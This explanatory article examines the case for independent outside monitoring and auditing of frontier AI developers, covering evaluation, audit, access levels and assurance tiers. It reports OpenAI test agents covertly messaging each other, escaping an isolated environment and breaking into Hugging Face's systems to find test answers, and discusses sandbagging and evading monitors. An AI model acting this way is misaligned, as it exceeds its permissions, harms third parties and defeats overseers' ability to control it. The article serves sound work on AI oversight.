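# An independent referee for AI risk: the case for outside monitoring and whether it can work

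## What a third-party referee for AI would do

A third-party referee for artificial intelligence is a body that observes AI developers, the companies that train AI models, judges whether a serious risk is emerging and warns others if it is. It is independent of those companies. It would mainly watch the frontier developers, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others. No organisation yet does this whole job for all of them, but several do parts of it, and in the last months of 2026 the largest American developers promised to let outsiders do more.

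The phrase comes from Elon Musk. On 1 November 2023, at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park, Musk told reporters that the aim was "a framework for insight", with an independent referee that could "observe what leading AI companies are doing and at least sound the alarm" (Reuters, 2023). In the fuller version of that report, by William James, Musk conceded that he did not know what fair rules would look like. "You've got to start with insight before you do oversight," he said. He added that many people in AI worried that governments would write rules before they knew what to do, though he thought this unlikely. According to City AM's *Elon Musk says AI one of the ‘biggest threats’ to humanity*, he also wanted an "international consensus" behind the referee, and he ranked AI among the most pressing threats to human existence because it was advancing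 so fast.

Musk's proposed referee could watch and raise the alarm, but nobody would have to act on its warnings. The word "referee" oversells this a little, since a football referee can stop the match and send a player off. One day after making the proposal, on stage with the British prime minister Rishi Sunak, Musk used the same word for something stronger. He said regulation "will be annoying" but "having a referee is a good thing", as Seal reported in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’* (2023). Two people can both favour a referee for AI and want quite different things. The weaker version deserves study on its own, because people can set up a body that detects and warns before they agree on what to forbid.

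### Access, measurement, judgement, warning

The referee has to gain access to a developer, measure what it finds there, judge whether the result is dangerous, and then warn someone.

How much access a referee needs depends on how sure it has to be. At the low end, it can send a model inputs and read its outputs, much as any customer can. At the high end, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders examine the inside of the model, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, and the records of its decisions, and that they interview staff.

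A referee would use its access to gather evidence by measuring, for example, how often a model finishes a hacking exercise, how often it breaks an instruction when nothing in the test suggests that anyone is looking, and what share of the work done by AI agents inside the company is covered by the company's own monitors. The conditions under which each number was measured matter as much as the number itself.

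If a model completes six in ten hacking exercises, whether that is dangerous still depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, and what attackers could already do without it. The referee therefore needs a warning threshold, a level of evidence or capability at which it will raise the alarm. It will be more credible if it sets the threshold before seeing the score.

The warning then has to reach somebody who can act on it, such as the developer's board, a government, other developers or the public. These audiences can't all see the same document, because a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack would be useful to an attacker. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else.

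These steps can fail separately. A referee with excellent tests may never see the model the company uses internally, and one that finds a real danger may be bound by contract not to disclose it. The chances of failure also compound. If each of the four steps worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a real danger would lead to a warning only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). These figures are invented, but the calculation gives a reason to distrust any plan that perfects one step and relies on goodwill for the rest.

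### The bodies that do parts of the job

Five organisations come up often in this field. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research has operated since 2023 and is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It focuses on "scheming", which *About Apollo* defines as advanced AI covertly pursuing misaligned objectives. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute) is a US nonprofit think tank. Its cofounder, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that it works out how to make outside audits of frontier developers effective and universal. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models, often before release. Its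 American counterpart, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (AI Law Wiki, 2026).

None of the five is quite the referee that Musk described. METR and Apollo Research mostly test models, and they depend on developers for access. AVERI designs such a referee and campaigns for one. Brundage and colleagues credit the two government institutes' tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the institutes are independent only of developers, not of politics, and in the same paper Brundage and colleagues call for auditors free of both commercial and political influence.

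### Who else watches

A regulator has the legal power to hold back a product or fine a company, while a referee can only report what it finds. The main dispute about the idea is whether findings are enough. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, thinks they are not. Outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", she told Rubio-Licht for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Those tools include a duty to fix what the testers find and a way to tell the outsiders concerned when a check fails. Her objection is a reason not to rely on a referee alone, but a much weaker reason not to have one, since a regulator also needs someone to establish the facts. Keeping the referee separate from the regulator could also help, because a developer may be more willing to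 show an embarrassing result to a body that cannot punish it. However, a referee that publishes its findings can hurt a company even without legal power.

Frontier developers also have their own safety teams, which see far more than an outside monitor does. But these teams report to executives who want to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on them to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep the release on schedule.

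Individuals can also sound an alarm. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) linked his resignation to the loudest calls yet for the US government to step in. But whistleblowers speak about the part of the company they happened to see, and only when conscience or circumstance leads them to. When nobody speaks, outsiders learn very little, because staff may be content or afraid. A referee would inspect on a schedule and report whatever it found, so a year in which it reported no problems would offer some reassurance.

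Accident investigators arrive after the harm and work back to its cause. That may be too late for AI because, as METR argues in its case for early warning, events "could unfold too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious". The same people can watch for early signs of danger and investigate incidents, including near misses, which are some of the best evidence a referee can get. METR counts incident investigations among its own work.

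Musk has since come to favour monitoring by rival developers. In July 2026 he proposed that leading developers give one another a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". The government would act only if a company ignored a problem that another had flagged. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Musk's reason, which is that an official who does not work at the frontier will struggle to know whether a model is fit for release. That worry is fair, and rival labs would be skilled testers. But they would not be third parties, because each gains when another's release is delayed, and all of them gain if they agree to go easy on each other.

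### Evaluation, audit and monitoring

These three words mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An imagined case shows the difference. A developer finishes a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself. The developer's staff use the agent for two months before the company sells it to the public. The developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do about them. In it, the developer has promised to test every model for hacking ability before staff begin to use it.

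An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A week before the public release, outside testers give the agent a hundred hacking exercises, and it completes sixty. They now know that this version, with these tools and this much effort to bring out its abilities, can do at least that much. (A score of five would have been less informative, since the agent might have had abilities that the testers failed to bring out.) The testers can't learn from the score whether the company ran its own test when it promised to, or what the agent did during its two months inside the company.

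An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. The auditor reads the dated test records, talks to the engineers, and discovers that the company ran its hacking test five weeks after staff had started using the agent. Testing the agent would not have revealed this. But the auditor may miss a danger that the standard leaves out, and a company that promises very little will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing is worth little without meaningful standards and strong incentives to meet them.

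Monitoring is observation that continues over time. A month after the release, the company updates the agent, which begins to log in to systems with passwords it found in a customer's files and had no permission to use. The testers and the auditor have already finished their work, but someone watching the agent's activity logs could notice the logins within hours. The watcher cannot see an ability that no user has yet called on, or any activity the company does not log.

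The timing of checks also matters. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues say that even an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company adjusts the model or the software around it. They want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. They propose combining all three activities: periodic deep study of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

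Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above suggest. For Brundage and colleagues, "evaluation" covers the study of organisations as well as models, and "verification" means confirming one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for an examination of the technology and "assurance" for that examination plus a check on the company's processes, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. A developer that announces an audit may therefore mean anything from a few days of prompting to a search of its files, so it helps to ask what the auditor could see and what standard they applied.

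### From a remark to a set of pledges

Just over three years passed between Musk's remark and a commitment with a deadline. At the 2023 summit, several companies and countries signed a voluntary agreement to let governments test models, which The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) covered alongside Musk's appearance. In January 2026 AVERI launched with the argument, as Fortune (2026) put it, that AI companies should not grade their own homework. In May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Musk's own xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) presents as a sharp turn for an administration that had put speed first. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.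 On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to seat outside evaluators in his company's offices, and Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the plan within hours, by Ough's account. On 29 September Musk was among the executives who signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included an "independent external auditor", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 3 December the six signatory companies agreed to hire that auditor by the end of the month, though Stan, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. It is also unclear what that work will be. The September accord described an audit, in which the auditor would assess whether a company's internal controls work.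 By December the White House had described the task as "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

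## The case for a watcher outside the companies

The argument for an outside referee rests on four premises:

1. Signs of danger appear first inside AI companies, often in models that the public cannot yet use.
2. Companies have reasons to miss, delay or soften bad news.
3. An outsider can learn enough to judge the danger, and people will believe the outsider where they would doubt the company.
4. A warning changes what somebody does.

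The case depends on all four claims. If danger showed up first in products on sale, academics and customers could watch for it without anyone's permission. If companies reliably reported bad news, their own safety teams would be enough. An outsider who can't judge the danger only adds expense, and a warning that nobody heeds doesn't reduce the danger. Events at OpenAI in 2026 largely establish where danger appears and how companies treat bad news. They don't settle whether outsiders can judge well or whether anyone acts on what they say, so evidence for those claims has to come from actual outside reviews and from older industries.

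### Where danger shows up first

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the tests in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents, each working on its own task, found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a model the company had built for internal research and never meant to release.

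Someone at OpenAI first saw something wrong about six weeks before the break-in. By OpenAI's account, agents began leaving messages for one another during training in mid-May. A team noticed the messages in late May, along with internet access that the company had not allowed. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages or what they meant, and the hacking tests resumed after the repair. By 11 July the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

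Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen those signs, because nobody outside had the model. Testing it through an ordinary product might not have revealed them either. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Suppose a model misbehaves in one run out of ten under the company's internal conditions. With a drop that large, it would misbehave in at most one run in a thousand in the public setup, and a tester who tried a hundred runs would have about a nine in ten chance of seeing no misbehavior.

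The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, Anthropic considers customers' use less likely than use inside the company to lead to catastrophic harm from kinds of misalignment that it knows about or that appear only in certain contexts.

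But outsiders do sometimes notice a problem before the company does. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. As the victim, Hugging Face was well placed to notice, but only once the harm had begun. Deliberate misuse mostly involves models already on sale, and even there the company is often best placed to see it. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes a September report in which Anthropic listed abuses it had disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. So the premise is strongest for unreleased models, where only the company can see the early signs, and weaker for models already on sale.

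### How companies handle bad news

A company can miss a warning without meaning to. According to OpenAI's account, a team saw a problem, but the message never reached the people who could have stopped the tests. This kind of failure happens in most large organisations. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, is more critical, saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

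A New York Times report suggests that OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of security. The report, reprinted as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the attack, raising concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

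The employees were worried about the right thing. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of trouble, and it ran this software on many training runs, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI has since worked out that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. (It had learned a good deal from the incident by then, so the monitors it had in the spring might have done worse.)

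OpenAI disputes that it ignores its staff. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, though he accepted that its safety work had to improve faster, according to Yang's (2026) Chinese summary of the Times article for the news site DoNews. Even with good channels, a company can repeatedly decide that its release date matters more than the concerns raised. The two employees spoke anonymously, but the newspaper had seen their messages. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff were raising concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

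The evidence of delay is weaker. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day. By 24 July it had promised a technical report but given no date (Fortune, 2026), and the report appeared on 26 August. Five weeks isn't long for a complicated investigation, but the company chose the date, and until then other developers running similar tests had to decide how worried to be without most of the details.

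Softening is the hardest of these to prove, because outsiders rarely see both what a company knows and what it publishes. METR is an exception, having compared Anthropic's private and public risk reports. The best general evidence is an admission by Amodei, quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Anthropic's model cards (the documents it publishes with each model) and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but, he said, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". His point was that readers cannot tell a complete report from a selective one, however long it is and however honest its authors are. He was not admitting to having hidden anything.

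Companies also have reasons to face bad news. A model that attacks strangers is bad for business, and OpenAI published an unflattering account of its own failure. Companies are probably most tempted to ignore a danger before anything has gone wrong, when they would have to miss a release date over something that is still a guess. Brundage worried about this in March 2025, after OpenAI published a blog post about its approach to safety. He thought the post's position was that concerns are alarmist unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping" (Fortune, 2025). A company that waited for such evidence before slowing down would have received it from Hugging Face sixteen months later.

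### Whether an outsider can judge, and be believed

Outside evaluators may have little to add because the people who build a model know it better than they do. Letting evaluators stay longer partly addresses this. In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

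A referee may not need to close that gap completely. At OpenAI, a team had already seen the agents' messages and two employees had complained about monitoring, but the employees had no one to tell who didn't also have a product to release. An outsider who had heard from them would not have needed to understand the models better than they did.

That only works if staff feel able to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three members of its safety team, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was METR's technical contact for its review of the incident, and he says the company told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI says all three mishandled sensitive information, and it has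 not linked the firings to METR or to the incident. An outsider can't easily tell who is right. But the three wrote in a joint letter that their colleagues were now afraid to speak up. If that is so, an evaluator working inside the company will learn less than the access agreement provides for.

A deeper problem is that perhaps nobody, inside the companies or outside, knows enough to judge the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

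Cotra is right about the large question of how likely a model is to turn on its users. But many useful questions are smaller, such as whether the monitors were running, whether anyone on the staff had asked for them, and whether the tests resumed before somebody had explained the outage. With access to the right records and people, a competent outsider could have answered all of these at OpenAI in June or early July, and the answers would have been alarming enough. A referee that kept to questions like these can't replace the science, because it would miss dangers that leave no trace in a company's conduct, but it could start now.

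A little evidence suggests that people will believe an outside investigator. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, investigated the incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. Ball points out that when Amodei used the attack to argue for slowing down, he cited METR's investigation rather than an internal one. But Amodei already admired METR's work, so his example is weak evidence of how a sceptical politician or investor would react.

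A trusted referee can also make people feel safer than they are. Suppose that ten models in a hundred are dangerous, and that a referee catches half of these and never raises a false alarm. It flags five models and gives the other 95 a clean report. Five of those 95 are still dangerous, so a clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to a little over 5 per cent. That reduction is useful, but if the developer responds by dropping its own precautions, or a government decides that the problem is under control, everyone may end up worse off than with no referee.

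To avoid creating false confidence, the referee should describe what it examined, how hard it looked and what it would probably have missed, and should not issue anything that resembles a certificate. Cotra similarly prefers publishing the evidence so that others can weigh it. How well real referees can estimate their own miss rate must be judged from the record of outside testing, and without such an estimate the objection about false confidence stands.

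### Whether anyone acts on a warning

This premise has the least support. If the Times report is right, the two employees' warning changed nothing, and the team that saw the agents' messages in May did not get the tests stopped either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a similar account in 2024. He recalled that OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" to review new models before release, but that such safety protocols rarely seemed to slow anything down, NZ Herald reported.

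In response to the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training, and as of late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. The company also made monitoring compulsory for many more tests and training runs. When the most severe alerts go off, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", but it had a real victim. The response is evidence that companies act after an accident, which few people doubted. A referee is supposed to get them to act without one.

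A chief executive's own warning may not be enough either. In September Amodei wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly. By November an outside group said Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The gap between the warning and the conduct is large, though Amodei had not exactly broken a promise. The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was to admit outside evaluators, and the limits on speed were to come from agreement among companies.

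An outsider's warning may carry more weight than an employee's. An executive can ignore an employee's email in private, with few consequences. Ignoring a referee would be harder if the board and a government had received the same warning, because each would later have to explain why it did nothing. This is plausible, but it is a guess until someone can point to cases where an outside warning changed a decision without an accident prompting it. Amodei does not seem to trust warnings alone. In June he called for a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would cover embedded evaluators, testing and audits.

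### Cheaper ways to find out

A referee costs money and needs scarce experts, so it makes sense to ask first whether publication, whistleblowers or lawsuits would be enough.

Publication has obvious appeal, but companies can't safely publish everything. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said after the attack that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require more openness from developers, though by June Amodei thought they were no longer enough. Anthropic also says that some information would help attackers and that some, like details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Keeping attack methods secret is easy to defend, but secrecy about computing power deserves more suspicion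 because it protects the company at least as much as the public.

Allison-Hope and Wallace ask what companies should publish, for whom, and to inform which decisions. A customer choosing a product or an official planning for a cyberattack cannot check what a company left out of its published material, but a referee with access to the private version could. Publication and refereeing therefore work better together, and the more companies publish, the less the referee would have to do.

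Whistleblowers cost almost nothing and can reveal what a company would hide from outsiders it invites in. The public learned about the two OpenAI employees' emails because people talked to a newspaper. But the story appeared on 29 September, more than two months after the attack and many months after the emails. Speaking out can also carry serious personal risks. In 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI staff asked for better whistleblower protection, more transparency and more regulation, according to OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024). They said that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic put similar clauses in its severance agreements.

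The 2024 group also shows how little outsiders can do with a general alarm. Sherwood News found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of the GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. That may have been all he was free to say, but it left readers with a frightening forecast and hardly anything to check. Protecting whistleblowers would be worthwhile even with a referee, and the referee would be a natural place for them to take their concerns because it could inspect the records.

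A company that expects to be held liable for the harm it causes has a financial reason to look for danger before anyone forces it to, and insurers who would share the cost might monitor it too. The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks the warnings OpenAI ignored would be "Exhibit One" in any suit against it. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), he compares them to the Ford Pinto scandal of the 1970s, in which critics accused Ford of selling a car it knew was prone to fires, and he predicts high punitive damages.

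The Hugging Face case is not a promising start for that approach. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but after OpenAI came forward, Delangue said he believed there had been "no malicious intent" and praised OpenAI's help. Amodei considered the economic damage minimal, so ordinary compensation would barely affect a frontier developer. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which few companies could pay for. Liability is likely to work best for harms large enough to hurt a company but small enough for it to pay.

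Lawsuits can also discourage the candour that safety depends on. If an employee's email about a safety concern becomes the main exhibit in court, the company's lawyers will advise staff to stop writing such emails, and the next outside investigator will find less evidence. A referee that regularly interviewed staff and kept its own dated notes would make this advice less useful, because the concerns would already be on record where the company could not delete them.

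## What the referee is allowed to see

A referee can judge only what a developer lets it see. Access ranges from using the product that any customer can buy to working inside the company, and deeper access takes more of the developer's staff time and exposes more of its secrets. The question of whether AI is speeding up a company's own research helps show what each kind of access is worth. It matters because a company whose models help build better models may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has planned for. In 2026 METR used several kinds of access to try to answer this question for Anthropic.

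### From the public product to the model's internals

A referee with access only to the public product can test each released model and plot the scores over time. If the line steepens, the company is improving its models faster. But the plot leaves out unreleased models, and it can't show whether AI, more computing power or more staff caused the speedup. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a product's guardrails can hide what the model can do, so its scores may be too low, and that limits on how fast a tester can query the model may leave too few results for sound statistics.

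Black-box access lets the referee test the next model before its release. METR (2026) had this access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days. Its testers gave the model an open-ended research task with a written report at the end, and a cut-down version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. A high score on such tasks would show that the model can do pieces of research, but not that Anthropic's researchers use it this way or that it saves them time. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff.

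Some developers also lend testers a version of the model without its safeguards. This helps a great deal in tests of hacking or biology, where a tester can easily mistake a refusal for inability. It probably helps little in tests of research ability, since a model seldom has reason to refuse ordinary programming work. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, are more useful here. They can help a tester see whether the model failed a research task because it lacked the skill or misread the instructions. METR could read them for Mythos 5.1.

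Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a certain short, dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who samples 1,000 answers has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the tester can read the probabilities, they can instead feed in the answer and calculate its likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, where the tester trains the model a little further to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

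White-box access lets evaluators see everything in a model, including its activations, the internal signals that pass through it as it works. Researchers have used it on openly available models to find harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying this on a closed commercial model.

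For the research question, even full white-box access would help only indirectly. A model's activations might reveal whether it was holding back on research tasks, which would let the referee trust the other scores more. But the referee would still have to study the company to learn how its engineers spent the last six months, because the model's weights don't contain that information.

### Inside the company

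Internal documents show the referee the company's own estimates and its doubts about them. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed more doubt. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. Someone who read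 only the public version would have had little reason to suspect that the company was so close to that threshold.

Documents contain only what somebody chose to write down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the internal report alone, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight.

With internal data, the referee can check the company's answer and test rival explanations. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and records of how much staff used AI. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks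 into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The compute records mattered most for working out the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). An outsider who didn't know how much compute the company had used could not have ruled this explanation out.

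To estimate how much of the acceleration is due to AI, METR could also draw on employee surveys and about fifteen interviews. Staff can describe which jobs they now hand to a model and where the work still gets stuck, although they may misjudge how much faster they have become. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. For example, if the company's speed of progress has doubled from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI.

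Even with this access, METR's estimate of the acceleration remained imprecise. Bot Mutiny reports that it ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The access helped METR narrow down the causes more than it helped measure the acceleration. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

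### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The reader of an audit needs to know how far to trust it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper that launched AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lowest level, auditors mostly take the company's word, while at the highest they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
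|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; black-box access to several versions, reasoning traces, safety filters that can be switched off, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
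| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, compute records, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; broken promises in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
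| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several independent teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues admit that their cost estimates are loose. The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, don't exist yet. In January 2026 they estimated that AAL-3 could be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. One obstacle is compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power closely enough to be sure that it has not secretly trained a model. This is technically hard, so auditors at the lower levels largely have to trust what the company tells them about its computing.

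The paper recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI mainly because it is achievable now. Evaluators have already run early pilots, and even a few weeks of outside testing is better evidence than a company's assessment of itself. But the baseline is low, and Brundage and colleagues accept that work at this level would not count as an audit in some other industries. An audit's conclusions at this level also apply to only one system and go out of date quickly. An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would very probably have missed the trouble that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which came mostly from an internal model. The paper uses the term "portfolio blindness" for the mistake of checking the most visible system and treating it as typical of the company.

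AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, auditors base their conclusions on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examine is the one in use, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. An AAL-2 auditor at OpenAI that spring would have had a fair chance of hearing about the agents' messages, but could have missed them because it would have seen only a sample of the company's work. For the research question, AAL-2 is the lowest level that includes compute records and broad interviews. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to an AAL-2 audit in length and kinds of evidence, although METR was answering one question rather than auditing the company.

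When a company refuses access without good reason, the paper recommends that auditors infer that the missing information is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. This would give the company a reason to disclose information without forcing it to. The recommendations come partly from interested parties, since the paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing firm UL Solutions, all of which might do such work. But the paper's account of what auditors can miss at each level of access is unflattering to them, which makes it easier to trust.

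### How much access is enough

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to define it for tests of dangerous capabilities. They separate access to the model, information about it, and time to work, because more of one doesn't make up for too little of another. A complete description of the training data won't expose a hidden trigger that can only be found by examining the activations, and a tester who has only three days with the activations can do little with them.

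Time is often the scarcest of the three. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 a year later. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks testers can usually find only the obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer wait, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the testers end up examining a different version from the one it releases.

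The paper combines these elements into three packages. The lowest offers black-box access, including to model versions without safeguards, and minimal information. The middle one adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and details of how the company ran its own tests, and the highest adds white-box access and full internal reports. The authors consider the middle package "clearly within reach" for frontier developers because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. But they based the packages on public information, so they may have missed access that companies granted privately.

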